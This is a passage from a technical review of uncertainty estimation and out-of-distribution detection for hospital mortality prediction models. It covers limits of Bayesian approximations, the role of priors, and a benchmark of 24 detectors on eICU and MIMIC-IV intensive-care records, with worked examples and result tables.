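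The 57.5-point range comes from the most extreme patients and from an unusually large ensemble, and the range of a sample grows with its size. If the predictions for one patient followed a normal distribution, 200 networks with a range of 57.5 points would have a standard deviation of about 10 points. Five networks drawn from them would typically span about 24 points, which is still a large difference for a patient whose treatment may depend on the prediction.

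So the collapse is not complete. The recurrent networks had about six million parameters each and received medications, laboratory results and the text of clinical notes, which gave them more room to differ than a short list of vital signs would. The Leipzig studies' claim does not require complete collapse, because it concerns which patients the members disagree about, and the older study's results partly support it. Disagreement was larger on average for patients who died than for those who survived. It rose steadily with age, as mortality did, and was slightly higher in women, who also had slightly higher mortality. Predicted risk did not fully explain the disagreement, since patients with the same average prediction could have quite different spreads. Dusenberry and colleagues suggest that more training examples similar to a disputed patient would reduce the disagreement, but they did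 not test this idea or evaluate any OOD patients.

In one experiment, they did find higher uncertainty where there was less data. They trained a Bayesian version of the network that used probability distributions only for the embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each word or code. They then ranked the words in the clinical notes by the entropy of these distributions. Entropy is lower for narrower distributions and can be negative when the quantity is continuous. Common words such as "the" and "and", which each occurred more than 40,000 times, had entropies near −80. The most uncertain words, such as "labwork" and "anesthesiologist", occurred only a few hundred times and had entropies near −16.

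Each word has its own weights, and only training records containing that word can narrow the distribution over them, so the distribution for a rare word stays close to the prior. A non-Bayesian ensemble should show a similar effect, because the embedding of a code that never occurs in training keeps much of its random starting value, which differs between members. An unfamiliar diagnosis code might therefore cause more disagreement than an unfamiliar combination of ordinary readings. However, these networks first pool all of a day's entries into one block, so a single unknown code among hundreds of familiar entries may barely change the prediction.

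## Whether exact Bayesian inference would solve the problem

The Bayesian networks in the hospital comparisons only approximate the true posterior, and this approximation may cause their failures. Research on small problems partly supports this explanation, because exact inference restores some of the uncertainty that the approximations lose. But exact inference also misses some out-of-distribution inputs, and which ones it misses depends on the prior. This research uses synthetic points, images, text and ship engine measurements, but no clinical data, so applying it to patients requires some extrapolation.

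### Uncertainty that the approximations cannot express

An approximation can fail because none of the distributions it allows is close to the true posterior, or because fitting picks a poor one. In *On the Expressiveness of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks*, Foong, Burt and colleagues (2019) separated these causes for MC dropout and for the mean-field approximation, which Bayes by Backprop uses and which treats the weights as independent. They asked whether either method can give low uncertainty near two clusters of training points and high uncertainty in the gap between them.

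For ReLU networks with one hidden layer, they proved that there are simple cases where neither can. If dropout zeroes only hidden units and not inputs, the variance of the network's output f(x), which in a mortality model is the logit, is

Var f(x) = Σᵢ Var(wᵢ) hᵢ(x)² + Var(b)

where hᵢ(x) is the output of hidden unit i, wᵢ is its randomly varying output weight and b is a constant. Along any straight line, each hᵢ(x)² is zero on one side of some point and curves upwards on the other. The sum is therefore convex, so between two points it never exceeds the higher of the two end values. The mean-field bound is looser and covers only certain lines, including those through the origin. At a point nearer the origin than both ends, the variance is at most the sum of the variances at the ends. If the variance is 0.01 at each cluster, it can be no more than 0.02 in the gap.

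The cause is that the output weights vary independently. Suppose two hidden units both output 1 for a familiar patient, but one outputs 1 and the other 0 for an unfamiliar patient. If the two output weights each have a variance of 1 and always move in opposite directions, their variation cancels for the familiar patient, so the prediction's variance is 0 for that patient and 1 for the unfamiliar one. If the weights vary independently, the prediction's variance is 2 for the familiar patient and still 1 for the unfamiliar one. Such a network can become certain about the familiar patient only if both weight variances shrink, which makes it certain about the unfamiliar patient too. A better optimiser or a different prior cannot change this.

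The bounds probably apply to the mortality models of Ulmer and colleagues, which had a single hidden layer. After standardisation and mean imputation, a record with every feature missing sits exactly at the average of the training patients. With dropout on the hidden units, the logit variance is a convex function of the input, so even this blank record cannot have more variance than the training patients have on average. The bounds are less informative about other patients, because with 588 features a new patient will rarely lie between training patients in the strict sense that the theorems require. Foong and colleagues raise the same doubt about high-dimensional data.

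They also checked that the true posterior does not share the limitation, using two references. One was Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC), a slow sampling method that can come close to the exact posterior of a small network. The other was a Gaussian process, which a Bayesian network with suitable priors becomes when its hidden layers are infinitely wide, and which allows exact inference for regression. On two clusters of points in two dimensions, the references agreed almost perfectly. Both were much less certain in the gap between the clusters than at the data, whereas the mean-field and dropout networks were equally confident in both places.

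### Deeper networks and a test on ship engines

With two or more hidden layers, the restriction disappears in principle. Foong and colleagues proved that both approximations can then match any continuous mean and variance functions to any accuracy over a bounded region. In the mean-field proof, one unit in the last hidden layer represents the mean prediction. Another represents the desired uncertainty and connects to the output through a weight with mean 0 and variance 1, so it adds variance to the output without changing the mean.

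Ordinary training does not find these solutions. In the gap between the clusters, the standard deviation under both approximations was often about a tenth of the Gaussian process's, and adding layers did not help. When Foong and colleagues started training from weights that already gave the right uncertainty in the gap, training removed it. They conclude that the training objective is at least partly responsible. This resembles the lost zigzag in the Leipzig group's toy example, although that network was part of an ordinary ensemble.

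A test of whether the problem matters on real data used a ship-engine maintenance dataset with 14 features and 11,934 records. Each model started with five random records and then received 50 more, one at a time, always the record for which its prediction was most uncertain. If the uncertainty reflects missing evidence, this should work better than adding records at random. The table gives the error on held-out records, on a scale where always predicting the average gives about 1.

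| Method | 1 hidden layer, most uncertain | 1 hidden layer, random | 4 hidden layers, most uncertain | 4 hidden layers, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process (infinitely wide network) | 0.04 | 0.12 | 0.05 | 0.16 |
| Mean-field | 0.94 | 0.15 | 0.31 | 0.32 |
| MC dropout | 0.69 | 0.22 | 0.45 | 0.47 |

With exact inference, choosing records by uncertainty cut the error to about a third. With one hidden layer, the approximations did far worse than random choice. The mean-field network kept choosing records at the edges of the data and missed whole clusters near the centre. With four layers, choosing by its uncertainty was hardly better than choosing at random.

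Standard tests can miss this weakness. *'In-Between' Uncertainty in Bayesian Neural Networks* (2019), a forerunner of this work, reports that the mean-field method does well on standard regression benchmarks but can fail badly on versions that test the gaps between observations.

Better inference would probably have helped the variational and dropout models on hospital records. But the theorems do not cover deep ensembles, because training fits each member's weights together, so the weights are not independent. Ensembles still missed most of the same patient groups, which suggests that independent weights are only part of the explanation.

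### Exact inference without a link to the data density

Foong and colleagues mention that exact inference in a linear regression also gives a convex variance. An invented example, which comes from none of these papers, shows what this means for detection. Suppose an outcome equals wx plus noise with variance 1, and the unknown slope w has a normal prior with variance 1. The training data are 99 observations, all at x = 1 or x = −1. Each observation adds x² = 1 to the precision of the slope (the inverse of its variance), which rises from 1 to 100. The posterior variance of w is therefore 0.01, and the epistemic variance of the prediction at x is

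0.01x²

This gives a variance of 0.01 at x = ±1, where all the data lie. The variance is 0 at x = 0, where there are no data, and 1 at x = 10. A detector that used this variance would have an AUROC of 1 for patients at x = 10 but 0 for those at x = 0. Because the posterior is exact, approximation error cannot explain the failure at x = 0.

The prediction is certain at x = 0 because the model forces the line through the origin. Adding an unknown intercept with the same prior raises the variance to about 0.01 at x = 0 and 0.02 at the data, so the empty region still looks the most familiar. If the straight-line assumption is correct, the low variance there is justified. Posterior variance measures how uncertain a prediction remains given both the data and the model's assumptions, so it can be very small where there are no data.

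*Are Bayesian neural networks intrinsically good at out-of-distribution detection?* (Henning, D'Angelo and Grewe, 2021) makes the same point with an even simpler model, which allows only two functions that differ at every input. Once the data determine which function is correct, no epistemic uncertainty remains for any input, including those unlike the training data. Neural networks can represent far more functions, and many researchers assume that the functions that fit the data will therefore disagree away from it. Henning and colleagues tested this assumption with inference as close to exact as they could get.

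### Tests on clusters and rings

They started with Gaussian processes, where the prior takes the form of a kernel, a function k(x, x′) that sets how strongly the outputs at two inputs should vary together. The RBF kernel, which served as the measure of similarity in the SNGP example, depends only on the distance between the inputs. For regression with normally distributed noise, the posterior variance is

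k(x, x) − Σᵢ βᵢ(x) k(x, xᵢ)

where the sum runs over the training points and the βᵢ depend on the input and the data. With an RBF kernel, the first term is the same everywhere, and a training point can reduce it only for inputs close by. The result is roughly a constant minus the density of the data, which is what a detector needs.

The kernel of an infinitely wide ReLU network has neither property. Its prior variance changes with the size of the input, and Henning and colleagues found no clear relation between its values and distance. With one hidden layer, two input features and the standard settings of these experiments, the formula for the kernel gives a prior variance of

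1.5 + 0.25‖x‖²

This is 1.5 at the origin and 19.6 at a distance of 8.5. Even without any data, the network's uncertainty is 13 times as high for the distant input, much as in the linear regression.

The researchers trained on 20 points in two clusters and on 50 points in two rings, one inside the other. The rings are the harder test because the centre and the band between them are both empty. Only the RBF kernel gave high uncertainty in both places. The ReLU network did not, whether it was infinitely wide or of ordinary size and sampled with HMC. In a longer study, *On out-of-distribution detection with Bayesian neural networks*, two of the same researchers (D'Angelo and Henning, 2021) extended the work to classification, which is closer to predicting death. Sampled ReLU networks again disagreed little in regions without data. The argument that links the RBF kernel to data density does not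 strictly hold for classification.

These findings can be consistent with those of Foong and colleagues, whose wide ReLU networks were uncertain in the gap between two clusters, because a posterior can widen in one gap without following the density of the data everywhere. Foong and colleagues judged approximations against the exact posterior, while Henning and colleagues questioned whether the exact posterior is itself good enough for detection. Neither group tested an exact posterior on anything like a full patient record.

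Uncertainty also depends on the prior over the weights. D'Angelo and Henning used a one-dimensional problem to compare two priors that differed only in whether the variance of the weights shrinks as the layers get wider. Both models fitted the data well, but their uncertainty away from the data differed greatly. Foong and colleagues note that the usual default, a variance of 1 for every weight, gives the output of a network with four hidden layers of 50 units a prior standard deviation of about 1,000 at the origin. A medical team that chooses such a default for convenience also unintentionally determines which abnormal patients the model will be uncertain about.

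Better detection is therefore poor evidence of better Bayesian inference. D'Angelo and Henning point out that if nobody knows how well the true posterior detects OOD inputs, a detection benchmark cannot show which approximation is closer to it. The gains that Toure and Stephens reported on newborns are still useful in practice, but they do not show that the network's posterior is more accurate.

### What a better prior costs

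The natural defence of Bayesian methods is that these failures come from unsuitable priors, and that a suitable prior would restore the link between uncertainty and data density. This works in two dimensions, where D'Angelo and Henning obtained nearly the same behaviour as with the RBF kernel by replacing the ReLU with a cosine or by using an RBF network. SNGP applies the same idea with a prior based on distance in a hidden representation.

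The advantage did not carry over to images. D'Angelo and Henning trained Gaussian processes on pairs of handwritten digits, with 1,000 images per pair, and used either the other eight digits or pictures of clothing as OOD inputs. The length scale in the table is the distance over which two images count as similar under the RBF kernel.

| Prior | Accuracy on digits | AUROC, other digits | AUROC, clothing |
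|---|---|---|---|
| RBF, length scale 1 | 99.4% | 0.849 | 0.893 |
| RBF, length scale 5 | 99.5% | 0.892 | 0.979 |
| RBF, length scale 10 | 99.4% | 0.884 | 0.990 |
| ReLU network, one hidden layer | 98.9% | 0.884 | 0.995 |

The ReLU prior, which looked unsuitable in the ring experiment, detected clothing images almost perfectly and other digits about as well as the RBF prior did. This is evidence against the RBF kernel as a general remedy, and also against a very pessimistic reading of that experiment, since a method without a guarantee can still work on a particular test.

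The RBF kernel loses its advantage because the distance between raw images doesn't reliably reflect how similar they are. Some OOD images were closer to the training images than some ordinary test images were, so no length scale could separate the two groups. Hospital records would probably present a similar problem. With 588 complete, standardised features, the average squared distance between two patients from the same population is 2 × 588 = 1,176, or a distance of about 34. With a length scale of 1, their similarity is e^(−588), so every ordinary new patient looks completely unfamiliar. With a length scale of 34, their similarity is about 0.61, and moving one feature to ten standard deviations above its mean lowers it only to 0.58.

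A prior that suits the patients better is hard to build into a network's weights. D'Angelo and Henning note that the available methods need a set of inputs on which to enforce the desired behaviour. To get high uncertainty for future abnormalities, a hospital would have to include inputs that cover them in that set. This is close to training on OOD examples, and it assumes the hospital already knows which abnormalities to expect.

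A prior that improves prediction can also make detection worse. D'Angelo and Henning fitted noisy observations of a repeating wave. With an RBF prior, uncertainty grew outside the observed range, but with a prior that allowed only repeating functions, the model confidently continued the wave there. The second prior also roughly halved the test error within the observed range (0.014 against 0.029). In medicine, a prior that the risk of death keeps rising as blood pressure falls could improve predictions for patients with rarely seen values, but it would also remove some of the uncertainty that marks those patients as rare. The wave is a single example, and D'Angelo and Henning claim only that good prediction and good detection can conflict.

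### Whether a classifier's uncertainty is the right quantity

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, go further and argue that no improvement to the prior or the inference would be enough. A classifier's uncertainty is about which of its known labels applies, while OOD detection is about whether the input came from the training distribution. They trained a small network to tell cars from trucks and tested it on dogs. It labelled the dogs as trucks with high confidence, almost the same as for real trucks. Training did not push the network to learn what a dog looks like, because that would not have helped it separate the two vehicles.

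Larger models have the same problem. Li and colleagues tested 14 networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, against three sets of OOD images. A threshold on maximum class probability that accepted 95% of ordinary images also accepted 66.5% of the OOD images on average. Ordinary photographs that show several objects had high uncertainty because more than one label fits, much as more than one outcome is plausible for a typical patient with an uncertain prognosis.

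Distance-based detectors are also affected if they measure distance in a representation the classifier learned. In a network trained only on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, the representations of dogs overlapped almost entirely with those of cats, and a distance score detected the dogs with an AUROC of 0.537. SNGP should reduce such overlap, but it does not determine which differences matter.

Li and colleagues want the probability that an input is OOD. By Bayes' rule, this depends on the ratio q(x)/p(x), where q is the distribution of OOD inputs and p is that of the training population. In their example, p and q are normal distributions with variance 1, centred on 0 and 2 respectively, so the ratio is e^(2x − 2). The points x = 3 and x = −3 have the same low density under p, so a density-based detector gives them the same score. But the ratio is 55 at x = 3 and 0.0003 at x = −3, so a patient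 at x = −3 is less likely to be OOD than an average patient at x = 0.

Most hospitals cannot compute the ratio because they do not know q. If abnormalities might appear in any direction, flagging improbable patients is sensible, and density-based detectors were among the more consistent methods in the intensive-care comparison. By this argument, every detector relies on an assumption about what abnormal patients look like, but low density can still be a useful warning. A team with examples of known faults can train an "other" class on them, but Li and colleagues found that this works only for new OOD inputs that resemble the examples.

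Their objection to Bayesian methods in particular is that epistemic uncertainty shrinks as training data accumulate. With unlimited data, the posterior settles on one set of weights, yet OOD inputs still exist. To illustrate this, they put a Gaussian distribution over the last-layer weights of an image classifier, using the same Laplace approximation as Kristiadi and colleagues. As the training set grew, OOD detection got worse and approached that of a single network.

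In the linear regression, increasing the number of observations from 99 to 9,999 reduces the epistemic variance at x = 10 from 1 to 0.01. The objection is strong for a score that also includes the noise in the outcome, because that noise has a variance of 1 and can easily obscure such a small amount. It is weaker for a score based on epistemic variance alone, which ranks the inputs exactly as before because the variance at x = 1 falls by the same factor. The uncertainty also does not vanish in every model. A Gaussian process with an RBF kernel keeps almost the full prior variance for a patient far from the training data, however many records accumulate elsewhere. D'Angelo and Henning likewise note that disagreement outside the range of the data may survive even unlimited data.

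Some evidence supports the claim that the benefit of Bayesian methods shrinks as data accumulate. Raina and Schmah (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection from Small Training Sets using Bayesian Neural Network Classifiers*, compared five Bayesian and four non-Bayesian scores on handwritten digits and small colour photographs, with at most 5,000 training images. The Bayesian scores did better than their non-Bayesian counterparts. Many medical datasets are no larger than the training sets in that study. But a small training set does not by itself make Bayesian methods effective, as the missed emergency admissions in the intensive-care comparison showed.

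## Near and far abnormality in a benchmark of 24 detectors on hospital records

If a classifier's uncertainty measures abnormality poorly, detectors that measure something else might do better on the same kind of patients. Azizmalayeri, Abu-Hanna and Ciná (2023), in *Unmasking the Chameleons*, compared 24 detectors on intensive-care records. Several detectors recognised patients from another database almost perfectly, but none could reliably identify patients from an unfamiliar age group. The benchmark did not include plain deep ensembles or MC dropout, so it offers only indirect evidence about ensembles, by showing how hard the tests are and how well other methods do on them.

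### The patients, the splits and the networks

The benchmark uses 54,826 adults from eICU and 18,180 from MIMIC-IV, a newer version of the Boston database, all of whom stayed at least 48 hours. The researchers dropped patients with missing values in the chosen features, which avoids the problems of mean imputation but excludes anyone who never had a particular test. They summarised each series of measurements with the same statistics and time windows as the 2020 study and added fixed characteristics such as age and sex.

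Three kinds of network predicted death in hospital from the first 48 hours: a plain feed-forward network, a ResNet and an FT-Transformer. A ResNet adds the output of each block of layers to the block's input, and an FT-Transformer is a transformer designed for tabular data. The FT-Transformer predicted best, with an AUROC of 0.891 on eICU and 0.801 on MIMIC-IV. The ResNet reached 0.879 and 0.773, and the plain network 0.857 and 0.756.

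For the far-OOD test, the researchers trained on one database and treated the other as OOD, using only the variables that both contain. For the near-OOD tests, they split a single database by one characteristic, for example training on patients over 70 and treating everyone younger as OOD. They also split eICU by sex and ethnicity, and MIMIC-IV by sex, type of admission and first care unit. In the care unit split, the training group came from the cardiac vascular unit. Canevaro, Schmidt and colleagues (2025) reused the eICU splits in *Advancing Out-of-Distribution Detection via Local Neuroplasticity* and note that the characteristic used to make a split is then removed from the features. Otherwise, in the age split, a detector could read the patient's age directly.

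The researchers labeled each test "near" or "far" according to how they built it. They did not measure how much the groups overlap, which matters a great deal for interpreting the results.

### Measuring distance inside a trained network

Seven of the detectors are density-based. They include PPCA and the autoencoder from the 2020 comparison, and the local outlier factor, which compares the density of the training data around a patient with the density around that patient's nearest neighbours. The paper also classes DUE, a Gaussian process on top of a neural network and a close relative of SNGP, as density-based.

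The other 17 are post-hoc detectors, which compute a score from an already trained classifier. Some, such as maximum class probability, use only the classifier's output. Others use its hidden representation h(x), the list of numbers the network computes for a patient just before its final layer, and measure how far it lies from the representations of the training patients.

The Mahalanobis detector fits a normal distribution to the representations of each outcome group, here the patients who died and those who survived. If m_c is the average representation for outcome c and Σ is the covariance matrix, the score is

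D²(x) = min_c (h(x) − m_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h(x) − m_c)

The matrix Σ⁻¹ gives more weight to deviations that go against the usual correlation between features. Suppose two standardised features have a correlation of 0.9, as two measures of blood pressure might. A patient at +2 on both has a squared distance of 4.2 from the average, while a patient at +2 on one and −2 on the other has a squared distance of 80. Each value is equally common on its own, so a range check on each feature would treat the two patients alike.

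The nearest-neighbour detector uses the distance from h(x) to the k-th closest training patient and does not assume a normal distribution. If the survivors form two tight clusters at −5 and 5 on some axis, with their average at 0, a new patient at 0 has a Mahalanobis distance of zero to the survivors. But the closest survivor is about 5 units away, so the nearest-neighbour distance is large. This difference could matter for mortality models, because "survived" covers many different kinds of patient.

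### Near-perfect across databases, near-random within them

The table gives detection AUROCs for some of the methods, averaged over five runs. The first three result columns are for models trained on eICU, and the last three are for models trained on MIMIC-IV.

| Detector | Network | eICU: other database | eICU: ethnicity | eICU: age | MIMIC-IV: other database | MIMIC-IV: care unit | MIMIC-IV: age |
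|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder | None | 0.965 | 0.551 | 0.500 | 0.998 | 0.794 | 0.568 |
| PPCA | None | 0.967 | 0.591 | 0.513 | 0.998 | 0.751 | 0.568 |
| Normalizing flow | None | 1.000 | 0.611 | 0.497 | 0.874 | 0.318 | 0.516 |
| Mahalanobis | Plain | 0.843 | 0.568 | 0.517 | 0.989 | 0.680 | 0.538 |
| Mahalanobis | ResNet | 0.969 | 0.584 | 0.516 | 0.997 | 0.740 | 0.554 |
| Mahalanobis | Transformer | 0.841 | 0.585 | 0.508 | 0.942 | 0.778 | 0.501 |
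| Nearest neighbour | ResNet | 0.912 | 0.592 | 0.501 | 0.930 | 0.577 | 0.543 |
| Maximum class probability | Plain | 0.512 | 0.471 | 0.463 | 0.134 | 0.660 | 0.524 |
| Maximum class probability | ResNet | 0.636 | 0.513 | 0.471 | 0.195 | 0.650 | 0.539 |
| Maximum class probability | Transformer | 0.743 | 0.484 | 0.481 | 0.661 | 0.776 | 0.534 |

Five methods exceeded 0.95 in both directions between the databases: the autoencoder, its variational version, PPCA, the local outlier factor and the Mahalanobis distance on the ResNet. Azizmalayeri and colleagues conclude that far-OOD detection looks almost solved. That seems right for these two databases, but differences in charting may again explain much of the separation, and recognising those differences is weak evidence that a detector would recognise a new disease.

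For age in eICU, by contrast, all 58 combinations of detector and network scored between 0.44 and 0.52. In MIMIC-IV the range was 0.47 to 0.57. The detectors did no better with sex in either database. Newer methods have not improved much on these results. Canevaro and colleagues developed a detector that compares a trained Kolmogorov–Arnold network with an untrained copy. In this type of network, a training example changes only the nearby part of each learned curve, so an input that falls on unchanged parts is probably unfamiliar. The detector did well on images, but on the eICU splits it scored only 0.505 for age and 0.614 for ethnicity.

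The first care unit was the easiest of the near-OOD splits, with AUROCs of up to about 0.80. Even on this split, the autoencoder would raise false alarms for 73% of a hospital's ordinary patients if it were set to catch 95% of the patients from other units.

Plain confidence did almost as well on this split, with an AUROC of 0.776 on the transformer, but the reason may have little to do with unfamiliarity. A cardiac vascular unit treats many patients recovering from planned heart surgery, most of whom survive. A model trained there would confidently assign them low risks and make less extreme predictions for sicker patients from other units. The same effect hurt detection of elective patients in the 2020 experiments, but here it would help. If so, training on the other units and testing on the cardiac patients should give confidence an AUROC below 0.5. The benchmark does not include that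 reversed test.

The transformer predicted mortality best in both databases, but the Mahalanobis distance detected patients from the other database more reliably when used with the ResNet. This may be because a ResNet carries each block's input forward, which helps preserve differences between patients, although it doesn't guarantee this as SNGP does.

### When confidence falls below chance

Models trained on MIMIC-IV were more confident about eICU patients than about MIMIC-IV patients. With the plain network, maximum class probability scored 0.134, so when an eICU patient was compared with a MIMIC-IV patient, the eICU patient received the higher probability 87% of the time. The autoencoder separated the two groups almost perfectly, so the records contained enough information to tell them apart.

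Scaling a single feature, as Ulmer and colleagues did, shows the same weakness. The table gives AUROCs on eICU, averaged over 100 choices of feature.

| Detector | Network | × 10 | × 100 | × 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local outlier factor | None | 0.844 | 0.894 | 0.905 |
| Mahalanobis | ResNet | 0.744 | 0.889 | 0.913 |
| Maximum class probability | Plain | 0.405 | 0.271 | 0.142 |
| Maximum class probability | ResNet | 0.494 | 0.351 | 0.168 |
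| Maximum class probability | Transformer | 0.509 | 0.558 | 0.713 |

Two scores from the same ResNet moved in opposite directions as the corruption grew. According to the saturation argument, a huge feature value pushes the predicted probability towards 0 or 1. It also moves the representation far from those of the training patients, which a distance score can still detect.

The same team built a correction on this observation. Azizmalayeri, Abu-Hanna and Cinà (2024), in *Mitigating Overconfidence in Out-of-Distribution Detection by Capturing Extreme Activations*, prove that if the predicted probability tends to 1 as a feature grows without limit, and the last layer is linear, then at least one value in the layer before it must grow without limit too. They therefore add a penalty for outsized values to whatever score is already in use:

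new score = old score + λ ‖max(h(x) − τ, 0)‖

The threshold τ is 1.1 times the 99.9th percentile of the values in ordinary validation patients, so the extra term is close to zero for most of them. The weight λ also comes from ordinary patients alone. With a ResNet on eICU, the correction raised the AUROC of maximum class probability from 0.479 to 0.695 when one feature was multiplied by 10, and from 0.132 to 0.936 when it was multiplied by 1,000. The AUROC of the Mahalanobis score stayed at 0.936 with the multiplier of 1,000, because the score already reflected the very large values.

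These gains come from the size of the activations, so they don't show that the classifier's uncertainty has improved. The correction is a way to catch faulty sensors with little computation. It doesn't change the score of a patient whose activations stay within the usual range, so any faults in that score remain.

Distance inside a network is not always a safe replacement either. In the 2024 experiments, on a ResNet trained on small colour photographs, the Mahalanobis distance scored 0.311 for pictures from other datasets, while plain confidence scored 0.884. Results on time series are somewhat more favourable. In *TS-OOD*, Gungor, Rios and colleagues (2025) found that most leading detectors performed poorly on such data, but that those which model deep features looked the most promising.

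### Why the transformer was less overconfident

On the transformer, every post-hoc detector scored above 0.5 in the far-OOD tests, including those that had failed badly on the other two networks. In 2023 the researchers suggested that attention, the mechanism that relates features to each other, helps the model represent ordinary patients better. In 2024 they gave a more convincing explanation, that the proofs of overconfidence for ReLU networks do not apply to the transformer because attention is not linear.

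The transformer was still not reliably uncertain about abnormal inputs. When the researchers trained the three networks on a two-dimensional toy problem, the transformer became less confident in some directions away from the data and more confident in others. On eICU records with one feature multiplied by 10, its confidence identified the altered records about as well as chance (0.509). Once a distance score or the activation penalty had corrected overconfidence, the ResNet often did better than the transformer.

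The results also depended on the training data. With the plain network, confidence scored 0.512 when the model was trained on eICU and 0.134 when it was trained on MIMIC-IV. Azizmalayeri and colleagues attribute this difference to the variety of eICU, which covers many hospitals. That is plausible, but eICU also supplied three times as many patients, and the benchmark does not separate the two causes. On scaled features, however, models trained on eICU were just as overconfident as those trained on MIMIC-IV.

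### Density models that prefer the wrong patients

Density-based detectors avoid the classifier's overconfidence, but they can fail in other ways. The normalizing flow in the benchmark learns a reversible transformation that maps the training records to a standard normal distribution. It computes a new record's density from where the record lands and how much the transformation stretches the space around it. After training on eICU, the flow detected MIMIC-IV patients perfectly, but it scored 0.318 on the care-unit split. In about two of every three comparisons, it assigned a higher density to the patient from an unfamiliar unit than to the patient from the unit it was trained on.

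Researchers had already seen this problem with images. Nalisnick and colleagues (2018) found in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* that deep density models can give higher probability to unfamiliar data than to the kind they were trained on. According to *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection* (2021), this tends to happen when the new data are "simpler". For instance, models trained on the varied photographs of CIFAR-10 give higher probability to pictures of house numbers.

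The effect can occur without a neural network. In an invented population with 100 independent features, each with mean 0 and variance 1, the most probable record has every feature at exactly 0. Yet practically no patient is near it, because the squared distance from the mean averages 100, with a standard deviation of 14. Suppose a second group has the same averages but a variance of 0.91, so its members are slightly more alike and their squared distance averages 91. A detector that uses the first group's exact density will usually assign higher density to members of the second group than to members of the first, which gives it an AUROC of about 0.32.

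That figure matches the flow's result, but it can't be fully explained by patients from other units being closer to the average, because PPCA also rests on a normal distribution and scored 0.751 on the same patients. The flow may have fitted the data badly. It did worst on splits of MIMIC-IV, the smaller database, where its AUROC also varied considerably between runs of the far-OOD test. Another density model, a variational autoencoder designed for mixed types of data, did barely better than chance when a single feature was multiplied by 1,000. A team that wants a density-based detector therefore has to test the particular model on its own records.

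### Two groups that differ on average but not patient by patient

The near-random results for age and sex may reflect how similar the groups are rather than a failure of every method. A hypothetical calculation, not taken from these papers, shows how two groups can differ in every feature and still be hard to separate.

Suppose the training patients have 100 independent features, each normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and every mean is 0.2 higher in the new group. If heart rate has a standard deviation of 15 beats per minute, this is a difference of three beats per minute. With a few thousand patients in each group, all 100 differences would almost certainly be statistically significant.

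A detector that knows both groups can add up the features. The sum has mean 0 in the training group and mean 20 in the new one, with a standard deviation of √100 = 10 in both. Subtracting a random training patient's sum from a random new patient's sum gives an average of 20 with a standard deviation of √200 = 14.1. The AUROC is the probability that this difference is positive:

Φ(20 / 14.1) = Φ(1.41) = 0.92

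where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z.

When a detector is built only from the training patients, there is no reason to add the features up, because the training data don't show that they all moved upwards in the new group. The natural choice is the squared distance from the training mean, to which each feature contributes an average of 1 in the training group and 1 + 0.2² = 1.04 in the new one.

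| | Training group | New group |
|---|---|---|
| Average squared distance | 100 | 104 |
| Variance | 200 | 216 |

The difference between a random new patient and a random training patient now averages 4, with a standard deviation of √416 = 20.4. With a normal approximation, the AUROC is

Φ(4 / 20.4) = Φ(0.196) = 0.58

The second detector performs far worse, although it models the training data correctly. It does not represent the direction in which the new patients differ, and no amount of additional training data would add that direction.

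Irrelevant features cause much of the loss in detection performance. Suppose the new group differs in only one feature, which is 2 standard deviations higher. Distance measured on that feature alone gives an AUROC of 0.86, but adding 99 unchanged features lowers it back to 0.58. Lu and Ishwaran (2026), in *General OOD detection via model-aware and subspace-aware variable priority*, address this problem by training a random forest to predict the outcome and keeping the variables that matter for the prediction. They then measure a new patient's distance from comparable training patients on those variables only. They report that this works especially well for subtle shifts in particular features. The method assumes that the abnormality will appear in variables the model already uses. This is reasonable for protecting a prediction, but the method could miss a new disease with unusual signs elsewhere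 in the record.

Real features are also far from independent. The minimum, mean and maximum of the same heart-rate readings carry mostly the same information. If the 100 features were really ten features copied ten times, the detector built with knowledge of both groups would reach an AUROC of only 0.67, and the distance detector would reach about 0.52, which is about what the benchmark found for age. All 100 differences would still be statistically significant.

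### Failures of the method and limits of the question

Some of the reported failures are due to the method, and others reflect limits of the detection task itself. The clearest evidence of a method failure is another method's success on the same patients, because it shows that the records contained the information needed to detect them. Confidence scored 0.134 on patients for whom the autoencoder scored 0.998, and the flow scored 0.318 where the variational autoencoder scored 0.797.

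When every detector scores near 0.5, as with age and sex, the cause is less clear. The groups may overlap too much for any method to separate them, or they may differ in a way that a detector cannot learn from one group alone. Azizmalayeri and colleagues mention large overlap as a possible reason but did not measure it. A simple way to check is to train an ordinary classifier on labelled patients from both groups. If it also stays near 0.5, we can infer very little about the detectors from their failure. If it reaches 0.9, the groups do differ, and the remaining question is what a detector would have to assume to find the difference.

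The same check would help to interpret the 2020 tests on patient groups.

Azizmalayeri and colleagues argue that overlap does not explain poor results on scaled features, because multiplying a value by ten makes a clear difference. This is mostly right, but zero stays zero, and features such as the standard deviation of a window with a single reading may often be zero. On MIMIC-IV, the autoencoder, PPCA and the local outlier factor all levelled off at about 0.87, even when values were multiplied by 1,000. That is what one would expect if about a quarter of the altered records had not changed, since those records pull the average towards 0.5. If eICU has a similar ceiling near 0.9, the local outlier factor's score of 0.844 when values are multiplied by ten is close to the best possible result.

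### Whether a new hospital should count as abnormal

In the far-OOD test, a detector scores best if it flags every patient from another database. Wu, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *CCD*, study tabular foundation models, which are pretrained networks that predict an outcome for a new row from a table of labelled examples, without retraining. By contrast with the far-OOD test, their detector should accept a row from a new source, such as a new person or seller, if the row belongs to a known class, and flag it only if its class is new.

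Existing detectors confuse known classes from new sources with new classes. On a table of hand gestures, one model's median confidence was 0.98 for known gestures from familiar sources, 0.51 for known gestures from new sources and 0.76 for a gesture absent from its training data. Known gestures from new sources therefore looked more abnormal than the new gesture. Distance scores had a similar weakness, since data from a new source also lies further from the training examples.

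Wu and colleagues' remedy is to leave out some of the known sources, score their rows against the remaining examples, and use those scores as the standard for ordinary rows from a new source. Combined with several distances and the model's confidence, this gave an average AUROC of 0.818 over 14 tables, compared with 0.744 for a tuned nearest-neighbour detector. Few of the tables are medical, and a mortality model has no unknown class, because every patient either dies or survives. The nearest equivalent is a disease missing from all the training hospitals. But the procedure would suit eICU, where a team could leave out one hospital at a time to learn how unusual a new hospital's patients normally look before treating any of them as abnormal.

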